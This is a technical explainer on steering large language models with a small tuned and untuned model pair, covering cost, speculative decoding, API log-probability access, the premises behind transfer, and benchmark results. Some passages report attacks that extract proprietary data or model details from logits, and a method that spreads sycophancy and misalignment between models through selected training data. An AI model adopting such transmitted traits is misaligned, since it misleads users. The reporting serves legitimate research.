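Mitchell and colleagues tested a safeguard that uses the second grouping. At each position, they took the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under the small tuned model exceeded a threshold, as in nucleus sampling. They applied the usual correction from the two base models only to tokens in this set. The other tokens kept their probabilities from the small tuned model, before the final normalisation. With a threshold of 0.8, the set in the example would contain only Boston and Paris. The code fragment would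 keep its weight of 0.0001 and almost never appear, while Paris would still have a probability of about 70%.

Three thresholds were tested on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and scored its helpfulness by estimating how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

| Threshold | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
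| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the gains as modest, which may overstate them. The mildest truncation reduced errors by 4%, which would be about three errors over the 256 prompts they drew from each dataset. The two stricter thresholds increased errors by about a sixth, perhaps because they also blocked useful corrections. Helpfulness hardly changed. The results suggest that runaway tokens were uncommon in this setting, where the small and large models came from one family and had probably learned similar estimates for rare tokens. The results are weaker evidence about pairs from a different family.

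Merchant and Levy tried a different rule that cannot promote a junk token. It uses the small pair only to rank tokens by how strongly they are associated with the unwanted data, then blocks the *k* highest. This suits unlearning, which aims to suppress something. It would not fully imitate fine-tuning, which also has to raise the probability of tokens that the large model rarely chooses.

### The cost of running three models

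Each new token requires one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models. If the large model has *N* weights and each small model has *n*, the small models add about 2*n*/*N* of the large model's computation. Two small models with 7 billion weights each add about 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight model and about 108% to that of a 13-billion-weight model.

Liu and colleagues measured somewhat larger slowdowns for Llama 2. Across short and long prompts and outputs, the steered model took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as a tuned model of the same size at 13 billion weights, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at 70 billion. They attribute most of the slowdown to running the three models one after another. When they ran the models at the same time in a pilot test, generation took about as long as with a tuned model, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

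Merchant and Levy tested the parallel arrangement more thoroughly, on servers with eight GPUs. One small pair served several copies of the large model, and the GPUs exchanged logits at every token. Across more than 1,200 combinations of model sizes and vocabularies, the extra GPU time stayed close to 2*n*/*N*. The added delay for the user was mostly below 0.1%, rising to between 0.2% and 0.5% when the large model had fewer than 20 billion weights and the vocabulary was at its largest. With enough hardware, steering adds almost no delay, but it still uses the extra GPU time.

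The added computation depends heavily on how small the pair can be. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same rule with α = 1 to transfer mathematical reasoning from small models to larger ones. Their strongest configuration steers a 32-billion-weight model with a pair of 14-billion-weight models, which adds about 88% to the computation for every token. They ran it on eight GPUs in a modified version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and one run over 500 mathematics problems took about half an hour. They favor the method because it saves GPU memory in training, and they estimate that tuning the small model and running all three needs up to 50% less than reinforcement learning on the large model.

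Merchant and Levy reduced the added computation to almost nothing by replacing their small neural networks with trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it using a table of stored counts. For unlearning, the trigram models worked surprisingly well when the questions closely resembled the training text, but they failed almost entirely on a benchmark of more complex questions.

Tuning uses compute once, while steering uses extra compute for every token generated. The large model can instead be trained to imitate its own steered output, which is called distillation, and the small pair can then be discarded. Merchant and Levy calculated when this takes less compute overall. By their formula, if the large model is ten times the size of each small one, distillation breaks even when users have generated 16 times as many tokens as its training would process. Steering therefore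 uses less compute for experiments and occasional jobs, but a heavily used service would do better to distil, which requires access to the large model's weights.

Steering only some of the tokens might also save computation. Proxy tuning changed the base model's first choice at no more than a quarter of positions on each of four benchmarks, most often near the start of a response. But Liu and colleagues found that steering only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the unsteered base model tended to return to endless repetition.

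### Speculative decoding

Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding to avoid much of the large model's work. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. Checking is faster than writing because a language model can score every position of an existing text at once but has to write new text one token at a time.

In EFT, the small tuned model drafts a block of tokens by ordinary sampling. The large base model and the small untuned model then each process the block in a single pass, which gives the logits needed to compute the combined distribution at every position. The program draws a token from each of these distributions, using the same random numbers as for the draft, and keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the token drawn here. It replaces that token with the one from the combined distribution, discards the rest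 of the block and starts a new draft from there. The final text is identical to what the slower procedure would have produced.

This saves time only if the small tuned model agrees with the combination at most positions, and Mitchell and colleagues found that it does. In a response about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, the correction changed the probabilities substantially at only a few tokens, including one in the calorie count. The large model made little difference to the polite opening and the advice about seasoning.

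The speed tests used the 7B pair to steer the base version of Llama 2 70B. One set of prompts came from everyday conversations with a chatbot, and the other from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| Tokens drafted per block | Tokens per second, conversations | Tokens per second, explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
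| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight were fastest, at 2.3 times the original speed on conversations and 2.5 times on explanations. Longer blocks are more likely to contain a disagreement, which wastes the tokens after it. The 70B model alone, without drafting, wrote 9.3 tokens per second on the explanations, which was slower than the steered system with drafting. This does not mean steering is generally faster than tuning, because a tuned 70B model could also use a small model's drafts.

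### Access to the large model's scores

The rule requires the large model's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but not the model's weights. It also requires a way to submit a partial response and ask for the next token. Running an open-weight model meets both requirements. With a private model, whether they are met depends on what the owner's API allows.

Liu and colleagues tried to bring a private model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, up to date with proxy tuning. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial reply, so the experiment had to stop after one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the tokens A, B, C and D matter. The 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021.

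The researchers made the small tuned model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on ten articles retrieved for each question. The steered answer was the option with the highest corrected score. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small model scored only 28.4% before this training and 37.2% after it. The gain is statistically significant, but the setting was favourable because the researchers had chosen the articles to match the test questions. They used the articles as an inexpensive substitute for training on recent web pages in general, which would probably have helped less. The experiment can no longer be repeated on the same model. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives the model's shutdown date as 13 September 2024.

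OpenAI has since raised its limit from five tokens to 20. According to *openai responses options*, part of the AI SDK, a programming kit for calling different companies' models, a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But many newer models return no log-probabilities. Merchant and Levy wanted a model to judge images by the probability of the word "Yes", and had to use the older GPT-4o mini because models such as GPT-5 nano do not provide them.

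Developers on OpenAI's forum describe the same pattern. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from March 2026, one user reports that the original GPT-5 models and the chat version of GPT-5.3 reject requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, another user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list when they also asked for a fixed output format. OpenAI's reference page lists GPT-6 models and warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. It is safest to assume that an OpenAI reasoning model will not supply log-probabilities unless a test shows otherwise.

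Google also offers partial access. Its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows how to obtain log-probabilities through the cloud service Vertex AI, using the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. According to the reference pages of LangChain, a programming kit, developers can request 1 to 20 candidates per position. A developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* (2026), that it lacked the settings for log-probabilities.

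An API that lists only 20 candidate tokens covers a tiny part of the vocabulary, which ranged from about 33,000 to 262,000 tokens in Merchant and Levy's timing tests. A developer can still reweight the listed tokens, as *DExperts* did with the top 100 from GPT-3 Ada, and this may be enough to choose between plausible wordings. It fails when the tuned behavior requires a token to which the large model gives a very low probability. Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on mathematics solutions that always put the final answer after four hash marks. With proxy tuning, the large models used this format in at least 99.7% of their responses, though only the small model had been trained on it. A list of 20 candidates might never include the hash marks.

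*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) surveyed 14 major vendors, including companies that sell access to open-weight models, and found that 13 had an API that could return token scores but only 8 returned them in practice. The survey was meant to show that an attack on private fine-tuning data was realistic, and such attacks give providers a reason to be cautious about releasing these scores.

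Another reason is that scores can reveal facts about the model itself. A language model's last layer uses a fixed linear calculation to turn a much shorter list of numbers into a logit for every token, so the possible outputs occupy only a small part of the space of all score lists. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) used this to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's list had 4,096 numbers, a detail OpenAI had kept private. The paper also warns that restricting the API to prevent this would remove a feature with valuable and safe uses.

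*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) presents another method that adapts a closed model by reweighting its token probabilities, using a small amount of data from the customer's task. It argues that wider access to logits would let customers adapt models while the weights stay private. Liu and colleagues also urge companies to share at least their models' output probabilities. The most capable private models mostly reason before they answer, and OpenAI has withheld log-probabilities from many of its reasoning models, so customers cannot steer those models with their own small tuned and untuned pair.

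## What must hold for the correction to transfer from a small model to a large one

The steering rule produces some text from any three models that share a vocabulary. That text will resemble the work of a tuned large model only if four premises hold, at least roughly:

1. Tuning shifts the predictions of a small model and a large model in the same way.
2. Normalising at every token comes close to normalising over whole responses.
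3. The small pair gives sensible scores on text that the large model wrote.
4. The small pair's difference carries behaviour and leaves out the small model's mistaken beliefs.

### Tuning shifts small and large models in the same way

The strictest version of this premise is that, at every position, S⁺ − S⁻ equals the change that tuning would make to the large model's logits, up to a constant. Steering with α = 1 would then exactly match tuning the large model, and the other three premises would be unnecessary. A looser version is that tuning multiplies the probability of each whole response by the same factor in both models, up to a constant for each prompt.

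Ouyang and colleagues looked for the strict version in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They expected to find it because they think this training mostly activates reasoning that the base model can already do, by raising the logits of a few tokens that begin a check or a change of approach. They used base and reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They ran models of different sizes over the tuned 32-billion-weight model's solutions to 50 competition problems and recorded the tuned-minus-base logits at every token. They compared sizes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The more similar the changes at two sizes, the more of the gap the smaller pair closed when it steered the larger base model.

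The result supports the premise only weakly, because it rests on at most six comparisons among four model sizes, all within one model family. A 14-billion-weight pair may steer the 32-billion-weight models better than a 1.5-billion-weight pair because it is better at mathematics, not because it is more similar to them. Cosine similarity is also a flawed measure here, since it ignores the size of the changes, although the rule adds them at full size. It also counts tokens that no model would choose, and adding a constant to every logit changes it, even though the probabilities stay the same.

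The same researchers also checked, at each position in the tuned 32-billion-weight model's solutions, whether the base model's first choice was the token that the tuned model had written. The two matched 95.2% of the time, so tuning changed the first choice at about one token in twenty. The steered model matched 96.4% of the time, so steering removed only about a quarter of the mismatches. With a large enough pair, steering still recovered most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds. The small pair's changes evidently helped the large model solve problems without making it write what its tuned version would have written.

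Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, use the same rule and a pair of 1.5-billion-weight models to make a 32-billion-weight model reason at length. In the appendix, they derive the small pair's implicit reward from the RLHF objective and show that the steering rule adjusts the large model according to that reward.

This holds for any small pair, because every tuned model has an implicit reward. The result matches direct tuning only if direct tuning uses the same reward and the same β, and training reaches the optimum in both models. Each log-ratio would then equal *r*/β minus a constant for the prompt, and the looser version of the premise would hold exactly. The appendix states its result for whole responses. The method works token by token, so it also relies on the premise about normalising.

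Supervised fine-tuning does not fit this argument, even in theory, because it moves every model towards the same fixed examples, wherever the model starts. A large model that already does part of what tuning teaches therefore needs a smaller correction than a small model does. Suppose 90% of the examples begin with a certain word, while the small untuned model begins with it 30% of the time and the large one 60%. Perfect training would bring both to 90%, which multiplies the word's odds by 21 in the small model but only by 6 in the large one. Steering the large model with the small pair would apply the factor of 21 and take it to 97%, past the target.

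*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) added vectors for particular kinds of reasoning step to the internal activations of base models. This closed most of the performance gap to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, with vectors added at only about 5–12% of tokens. It closed less of the gap to models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, although more at 14 and 32 billion weights than at smaller sizes. The paper's explanation is that imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, and that larger base models can already use more of them. If so, a small model's correction should transfer best when the small model was tuned by reinforcement learning.

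*W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a search method that uses a small pair as its judge, explicitly assumes that the small tuned model's probability for a response is proportional to the ideal large model's probability raised to a fixed power. With a matching assumption for the untuned models, the small pair's reward is a linear function of the large model's true reward, so both rank responses identically. These are strong assumptions, because any two answers with equal probability under the small untuned model must also have equal probability under the large one. That condition fails in the example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, where the small untuned model gave Paris and Boston 20% each and the large one gave them 30% and 5%.

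There is some evidence that a difference computed in one model can matter for others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports on Logit-Linear Selection, which gives a model an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy, and measures how much the instruction widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset. The method uses this measure to choose training examples, which leave out the instruction. DPO on these examples increased the trait in every model trained, compared with DPO on randomly chosen examples. This was training and not steering, but the direction of the change carried over between models.

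The clearest evidence against the premise would come from tuning a small and a large model in the same way and looking only at the positions where tuning changed the large model's top-ranked token. If the small pair's logit difference usually favoured a token other than the new one, the premise would be false where it matters most. Averages over all tokens can hide this, because tuning barely changes the predictions at most positions.

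### Normalising at every token comes close to normalising over whole responses

Instead of normalising once over whole responses, emulated fine-tuning divides the weights of the candidate tokens at each position *t* by their sum, $Z_t$.

If all three models are the same size, so that the large model is S⁻ itself, and α = 1, this sum is always 1:

$$Z_t = \sum_i p_{S^-}(i)\,\frac{p_{S^+}(i)}{p_{S^-}(i)} = \sum_i p_{S^+}(i) = 1$$

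When the large model is S⁻, the model S⁺ was tuned from, and α = 1, the corrected probabilities already sum to 1, so both ways of normalising give S⁺ exactly. Another base model of the same size would not cancel with S⁻. If S⁻ gives two tokens 50% each and S⁺ gives them 90% and 10%, the sum with α = 2 is 1.64 instead of 1.

In general, the weight of a response *y* before the final normalisation is

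$$p_L(y)\left[\frac{p_{S^+}(y)}{p_{S^-}(y)}\right]^{\alpha} = p_{steered}(y)\; Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T$$

where $p_{steered}(y)$ is the probability that token-by-token sampling produces *y*, and the *Z*s are the sums at the positions along it. The two rules therefore agree only if the product of the sums is the same for every response.

A two-token example shows how they can disagree. The first token is A or B. The large model gives each 50%, and the small models S⁺ and S⁻ agree with each other. The second token is c or d. After A, the large model gives c 90% and d 10%, S⁻ gives each 50%, and S⁺ gives c 10% and d 90%. After B, the large model gives c and d 50% each, and S⁺ and S⁻ again agree with each other.

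| Response | Large model | Ratio S⁺/S⁻ | Weight | Token by token | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 45% | 0.2 | 0.09 | 25% | 13% |
| A d | 5% | 1.8 | 0.09 | 25% | 13% |
| B c | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 37% |
| B d | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 37% |

The token-by-token rule picks A half the time, because nothing at the first position distinguishes A from B. The whole-response rule picks it with probability 0.18/0.68, or about 26%. After A, the token with high probability under the large model is made less likely by the small pair's logit difference, and the token made more likely by that difference has low probability under the large model, so both continuations are poor. The weights after A sum to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36, compared with 1 after B. This lower sum is the only sign that A was a bad start, and the token-by-token rule removes it by normalising the weights at each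 position.

Researchers in speech recognition and parsing call a similar problem label bias. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) explains that models normalised at each step are often barely able to revise earlier decisions. It proves that models normalised over whole sequences can represent strictly more distributions when each decision's score uses only the input read so far. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives an example of label bias harming an ordinary language model with no separate input.

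Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, approximately restore the missing sums. Their program writes several drafts at once, usually ten. It extends each draft by the token-by-token rule, then multiplies that draft's weight by the sum that the rule divided by. When the weights become too unequal, it draws a new set of drafts in proportion to them, copying the heavy drafts and dropping the light ones. In the two-token case, half the drafts would start with A and end with weight 0.36, while the others would keep weight 1, so the share of A would fall to 26%. As the number of drafts grows, the output approaches the whole-response distribution.

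They use GPT-2 to illustrate the difference between multiplying the probabilities of each token and multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for people who were both. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because words like "a" are likely after either prompt. They also scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

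The gains on practical tasks were smaller. When sorting words alphabetically, the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 got 26.2% right with the token-by-token product of two prompts, the same as with the better prompt alone. Using ten drafts raised this to 28.5%, although the margins of error overlap. For products, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the whole-response distribution was closer. When writing structured data, using ten drafts took a little over twice as long as the token-by-token product.

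Chan and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of models or prompts without dividing by those of an untuned model. Steering includes that division, which could make their remedy risky. In the earlier example of a stray code fragment, a badly estimated probability in S⁻ gave the fragment a weight of 1 and raised the sum at that position from 0.82 to 1.82. The remedy would treat that draft as promising and copy it. Small errors also build up over a long response. If the sums average 1.01 along one draft and 0.99 along another, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second after 500 tokens.

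The whole-response rule is also the right target only if tuning changes the probabilities of whole responses in the same way in the small and large models. If it instead changes the probabilities of single tokens in the same way, the token-by-token rule is already exact, and restoring the normalising sums would introduce an error. Because the program already computes these sums, researchers could record their product for many steered responses to the same prompt with little extra work. If the product varied widely and the responses with low products were also the worst, normalising at every token would be discarding useful information.

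### The small pair gives sensible scores on text that the large model wrote

The small models must score continuations of a text that neither would have written alone. In speculative decoding tests by Mitchell and colleagues, the small tuned model agreed with the combined model at most tokens, which is reassuring because it means the small model could have produced most of the text itself. The correction could still fail at the other tokens, for example after a step in a proof that the large model can follow and the small ones cannot.

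Razin and colleagues' results on paraphrased responses suggest that the log-ratio can fail badly on unfamiliar wording. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a smaller drop in accuracy. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the accuracy of the log-ratio of DPO-trained models was 3% lower on average than that of explicit reward models, and 7% lower at worst. Both sets of results concern the ranking of finished responses.

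Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by training the small tuned model further with DPO. They used mixed pairs, each contrasting a correct solution from either the large or the small model with a wrong one from the other. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems that they ran eight times each, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.7%, whereas DPO on the small model's own right and wrong solutions lowered it to 58.8%. These results fit the premise that the small model has to learn from the large model's text, but a gain of 1.5 points is only about five of 320 attempts. Training on the mixed pairs also lowered programming scores, probably because all the pairs came from mathematics.

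Zhang and colleagues also describe failures in which steering kept a solution going after it had stopped making progress. One geometry problem required noticing that a family of line segments all touch a single curve. The steered model set up the equations correctly but missed this, and repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. They attribute such cases to the small pair's tendency to lengthen the text, combined with the limits of the large model's knowledge.

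Another approach is to train S⁺ differently. *CPT* (2024), short for consistent proxy tuning, argues that ordinary proxy tuning optimises the wrong output, because it trains the small model alone and then uses it as one term in a sum of three. *CPT* instead computes the training loss on the combined output and keeps the large model and S⁻ frozen. This requires the large model's output for every training example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) reduces the number of queries with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the large model's outputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The training queries the large model only where the prediction is too uncertain.

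With this kind of training, the small and large models no longer have to shift in the same way, because S⁺ learns whatever change makes the sum correct. But the pair is then fitted to one large model, and developers may no longer be able to reuse it with others.

A direct test would measure how often the small pair's log-ratio is higher for the response that people prefer, both on responses written by the large model and on responses written by a model of the pair's own size. The premise fails if accuracy is much lower on the large model's responses.

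### The difference carries behaviour and leaves out mistaken beliefs

Subtracting the untuned model S⁻ removes the mistakes that the tuned model S⁺ inherited from it. If the small model wrongly associates Yo-Yo Ma with Boston equally strongly before and after tuning, the association cancels. The habit of answering a question about a birthplace with a place remains. Mitchell and colleagues therefore interpret the method as combining knowledge from the large base model with behaviour from the small pair. In their tests, steered models made fewer factual errors than the small tuned models alone.

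Mistakes that tuning adds or strengthens remain in the logit difference. Suppose tuning had strengthened the small model's error, so that S⁺ gave Boston 75% and Paris 10% instead of 45% and 40%. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the steered model would give Boston 42% and Paris 34%, even though the large model alone correctly ranks Paris first.

Tuning a small model on a larger model's answers can plausibly make it invent facts. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, fine-tuned a small model on answers from a larger one, and it gave more wrong answers to new questions than models fine-tuned on the small model's own answers. This fits the hypothesis that training a model on facts it lacks makes it more likely to invent others. Many small chat models are tuned on a larger model's answers, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. A general habit of answering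 confidently may do less harm in a large model, which can answer more questions correctly, but a specific falsehood that the small model learned in tuning would pass into the correction.

The subtraction keeps everything that tuning changed, knowledge as well as behaviour. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they used a pair of small models to bring GPT-3.5 up to date with the news. Undesirable behaviour can also transfer. Logit-Linear Selection transmitted sycophancy and misalignment between models, using preference data from an ordinary public collection.

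The premise that the correction transfers behaviour without factual errors is easiest to check on questions that the large base model answers correctly and the small tuned model gets wrong. If steered answers often repeated the small model's particular error, and the small pair's ratio of tuned to untuned probability was higher for that error than for the correct answer, the correction would be transferring factual errors along with behaviour.

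## How much of full fine-tuning is recovered: instructions, code and single tasks

If a small pair's correction were a perfect substitute for tuning, a steered large model would score as well as a tuned one on every test. Researchers measure how close it comes with the gap closed, also called the recovery rate:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered score} - \text{base score}}{\text{tuned score} - \text{base score}}$$

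If a base model scores 20, its tuned version 60 and the steered model 50, steering has closed 75% of the gap. This percentage is above 100% when steering beats tuning, and below zero when steering makes the base model worse.

Base models often score close to zero only because they do not answer in the expected form, in which case any model that answers questions at all appears to close most of the gap to full fine-tuning. It is therefore useful to compare the steered model with the small tuned model on its own as well. Anyone who steers with the small model already has it, and it takes much less compute to run than all three models together.

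### Following instructions

Liu and colleagues steered the base versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B with the logit difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 7B. They compared the results with the 13B and 70B chat models, which Meta had tuned with supervised examples and then RLHF. All the models used greedy decoding. The prompts contained no worked examples, because the chat models struggled to follow the format of such examples.

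The evaluation used five measures. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests, scored by how often GPT-4 prefers the response to one from an older OpenAI model. GSM has arithmetic word problems, and the last number in the response counts as the answer. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group, and a classifier judges whether the model's continuation is toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and is used for two measures. One is multiple choice, and in the other the model writes an answer, which two trained classifiers check for being both true and informative.

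| Measure | 7B tuned | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

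The paper reports an average recovery of 88.1% for the 70B model, and the rounded scores in the table give 87%. Recovery was weak on GSM, the arithmetic test, where the steered model solved 32% of the problems and the tuned one 52%. In the average, nearly half of that shortfall is offset by TruthfulQA's written answers, on which the steered model scored higher than the tuned one.

The 7B chat model alone would close 76% of the gap by the same formula, so steering the 70B model added only about 11 points. The 7B chat model already produced no toxic responses on ToxiGen, so that benchmark can't measure any benefit from the larger model. The tuned 70B model was far ahead of the tuned 7B model only on arithmetic and multiple choice, where steering covered 31% and 27% of the difference, respectively.

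At 13B, the method closed a reported 91.1% of the gap to full fine-tuning on average, and 77% on GSM. The GSM figure is higher than at 70B mostly because the tuned 13B model set a lower target. Meta's 13B chat model solved 32.4% of the problems, nine points more than the 7B chat model, while the 70B chat model solved 29 points more than the 7B one. The small pair seems to recover a smaller share of the gain from tuning when the tuned large model is further ahead of the tuned small one.

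### Why steering beat tuning on truthfulness

On the written-answer part of TruthfulQA, the steered 70B model gave true answers more often than the tuned one (92.3% against 85.8%) but informative answers slightly less often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can erase some of the knowledge a model gained in pretraining by overwriting the weights that store it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so that knowledge should survive.

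The explanation that steering preserves knowledge destroyed by tuning is plausible but fits these results poorly. The 7B chat model scored 81.3% on the written answers, higher than the 70B chat model's 79.6%, and a 7B model is unlikely to have more knowledge than a 70B one from the same family. The score must depend partly on something else, such as how readily a model challenges a misleading question or avoids a definite answer. The multiple-choice version uses the same questions, and there the steered 70B model was nine points behind the tuned one. If steering had preserved more knowledge, it should have had an advantage there too.

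At 13B, the steered model's lead on written answers was 1.6 points, or about 13 questions.

### Code

The code experiments used the same base models but a different small tuned model, Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code in general and then on Python. One test, CodexEval, consists of 164 Python functions to be written from their descriptions. The other used 200 problems from DS-1000, which are drawn from the programming site Stack Overflow. Both scores estimate the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a problem passes its automatic tests.

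| Large model | Test | 7B tuned | Base | Steered | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | CodexEval | 68.9% | 33.7% | 65.7% | 78.6% | 71% |
| 13B | DS-1000 | 53.6% | 26.2% | 42.8% | 56.9% | 54% |
| 70B | CodexEval | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 32% |
| 70B | DS-1000 | 53.6% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 67.6% | 28% |

The small code model alone beat the steered model in three of the four rows. In the fourth, CodexEval at 70B, the steered model led by 1.8 points, or about three functions. Someone with these models would have done better to run the 7B code model without the other two.

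Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that the extra general pretraining in L − S⁻ adds little to a specialised model. This needs some qualification, because general pretraining clearly helps an unspecialised model to program. The 70B base model scored 62.0% on CodexEval, and the 13B base model scored 33.7%. Much of what the larger base model learned about code probably overlaps with what the small model learned from code training. Adding both would then count the overlap twice, and would also add the larger model's tendency to produce text that is not code. The experiments did not test this directly.

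### Single tasks

For the single-task tests, Liu and colleagues tuned their own models at all three sizes. The tasks were TriviaQA, which has about 88,000 training examples, and GSM, which has about 7,500. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference or a listed alternative.

| Large model | Task | 7B tuned | Base | Steered | Tuned | Gap closed |
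|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | TriviaQA | 55.8% | 36.8% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 84% |
| 13B | GSM | 40.6% | 6.6% | 43.9% | 51.0% | 84% |
| 70B | TriviaQA | 55.8% | 45.2% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 98% |
| 70B | GSM | 40.6% | 9.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 76% |

These results are stronger than those for code. At 70B, steering beat the small tuned model by 7 points on trivia and 13 on arithmetic. With the pair tuned on arithmetic, the 70B model solved more GSM problems than Meta's fully tuned 70B chat model had in the instruction experiments (53.9% against 51.8%), so a pair tuned for the task helps much more than a general chat pair.

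Part of the gain came from format. Besides the four hash marks before the final answer, the steered models copied the angle brackets that enclose each calculation in the GSM training solutions. They could follow this format and still reason incorrectly. In one GSM problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, which earns her 18 dollars. The base 13B model answered 16 dollars with no working. Steered with the chat pair, it answered 18. Steered with the GSM pair, it bracketed its equations correctly but multiplied the four baking eggs by seven without justification, calculated 13 − 28 as 15 and answered 30.

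The 98% on TriviaQA is high partly because full tuning set a low target. The researchers also tuned the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a network's original weights and trains small matrices added to its layers. LoRA took the 70B model to 75.3% on TriviaQA, 12 points above full tuning, and steering closed only 58% of the gap between the untuned model and LoRA. This is better evidence than TruthfulQA that heavy changes to the weights can damage recall, although unsuitable training settings could also explain full tuning's lower score. On GSM, steering beat LoRA by 11.5 points at 13B but trailed it by 9 at 70B.

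Steering was attractive here because it required less training time. Fully tuning the 7B model on TriviaQA took 30 hours on four GPUs, while LoRA on the 70B model took 459 hours on the same hardware.

### Newer models

The Llama 2 results are dated, because Meta released those models in 2023 and models half their size soon did far better on the same tests. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that the tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 27B solved 85% of GSM problems, against 49% for Llama 2 70B Chat in the same set-up. The paper also reran proxy tuning on three model families as a baseline for its own method, which inserts words from a small tuned model wherever the base model is unsure. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and symbol puzzles.

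| Large model | Small pair | Base | Small tuned | Steered | Large tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 56.7% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 61.2% | 74.4% | 79% |
| OLMo 7B | 1B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 36.3% | 39.2% | 72% |

The gaps are approximate, because the researchers ran proxy tuning on 200 questions per test and the other models on up to 1,000. Even so, in all three families in the rerun, the steered model beat the small tuned one by at least five points, and the overall recovery is close to what the original paper reported.

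On GSM, steering closed about 84% of the gap for Llama 2 70B, compared with 53% in the original experiment, and about 91% for Gemma 2 27B. The improvement over the original experiment is probably too large to be chance, even with only 200 questions. Unlike the original prompt, the new one asked the model to walk through its reasoning. Fei and colleagues also considered only tokens that were among the 100 most likely for all three models, which may have excluded stray tokens that dividing by tiny probabilities can make too likely.

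The average was again good despite a bad failure on one task, which asks the model to join the last letters of several words. The tuned Gemma 2 27B got 82% right and the steered model only 25%, because the small tuned model (5%) and the large base model (7%) both mostly failed at it on their own. On GSM, the tuned OLMo 7B did worse than its base model (14.1% against 18.8%), so the share of the gap closed is not meaningful there.

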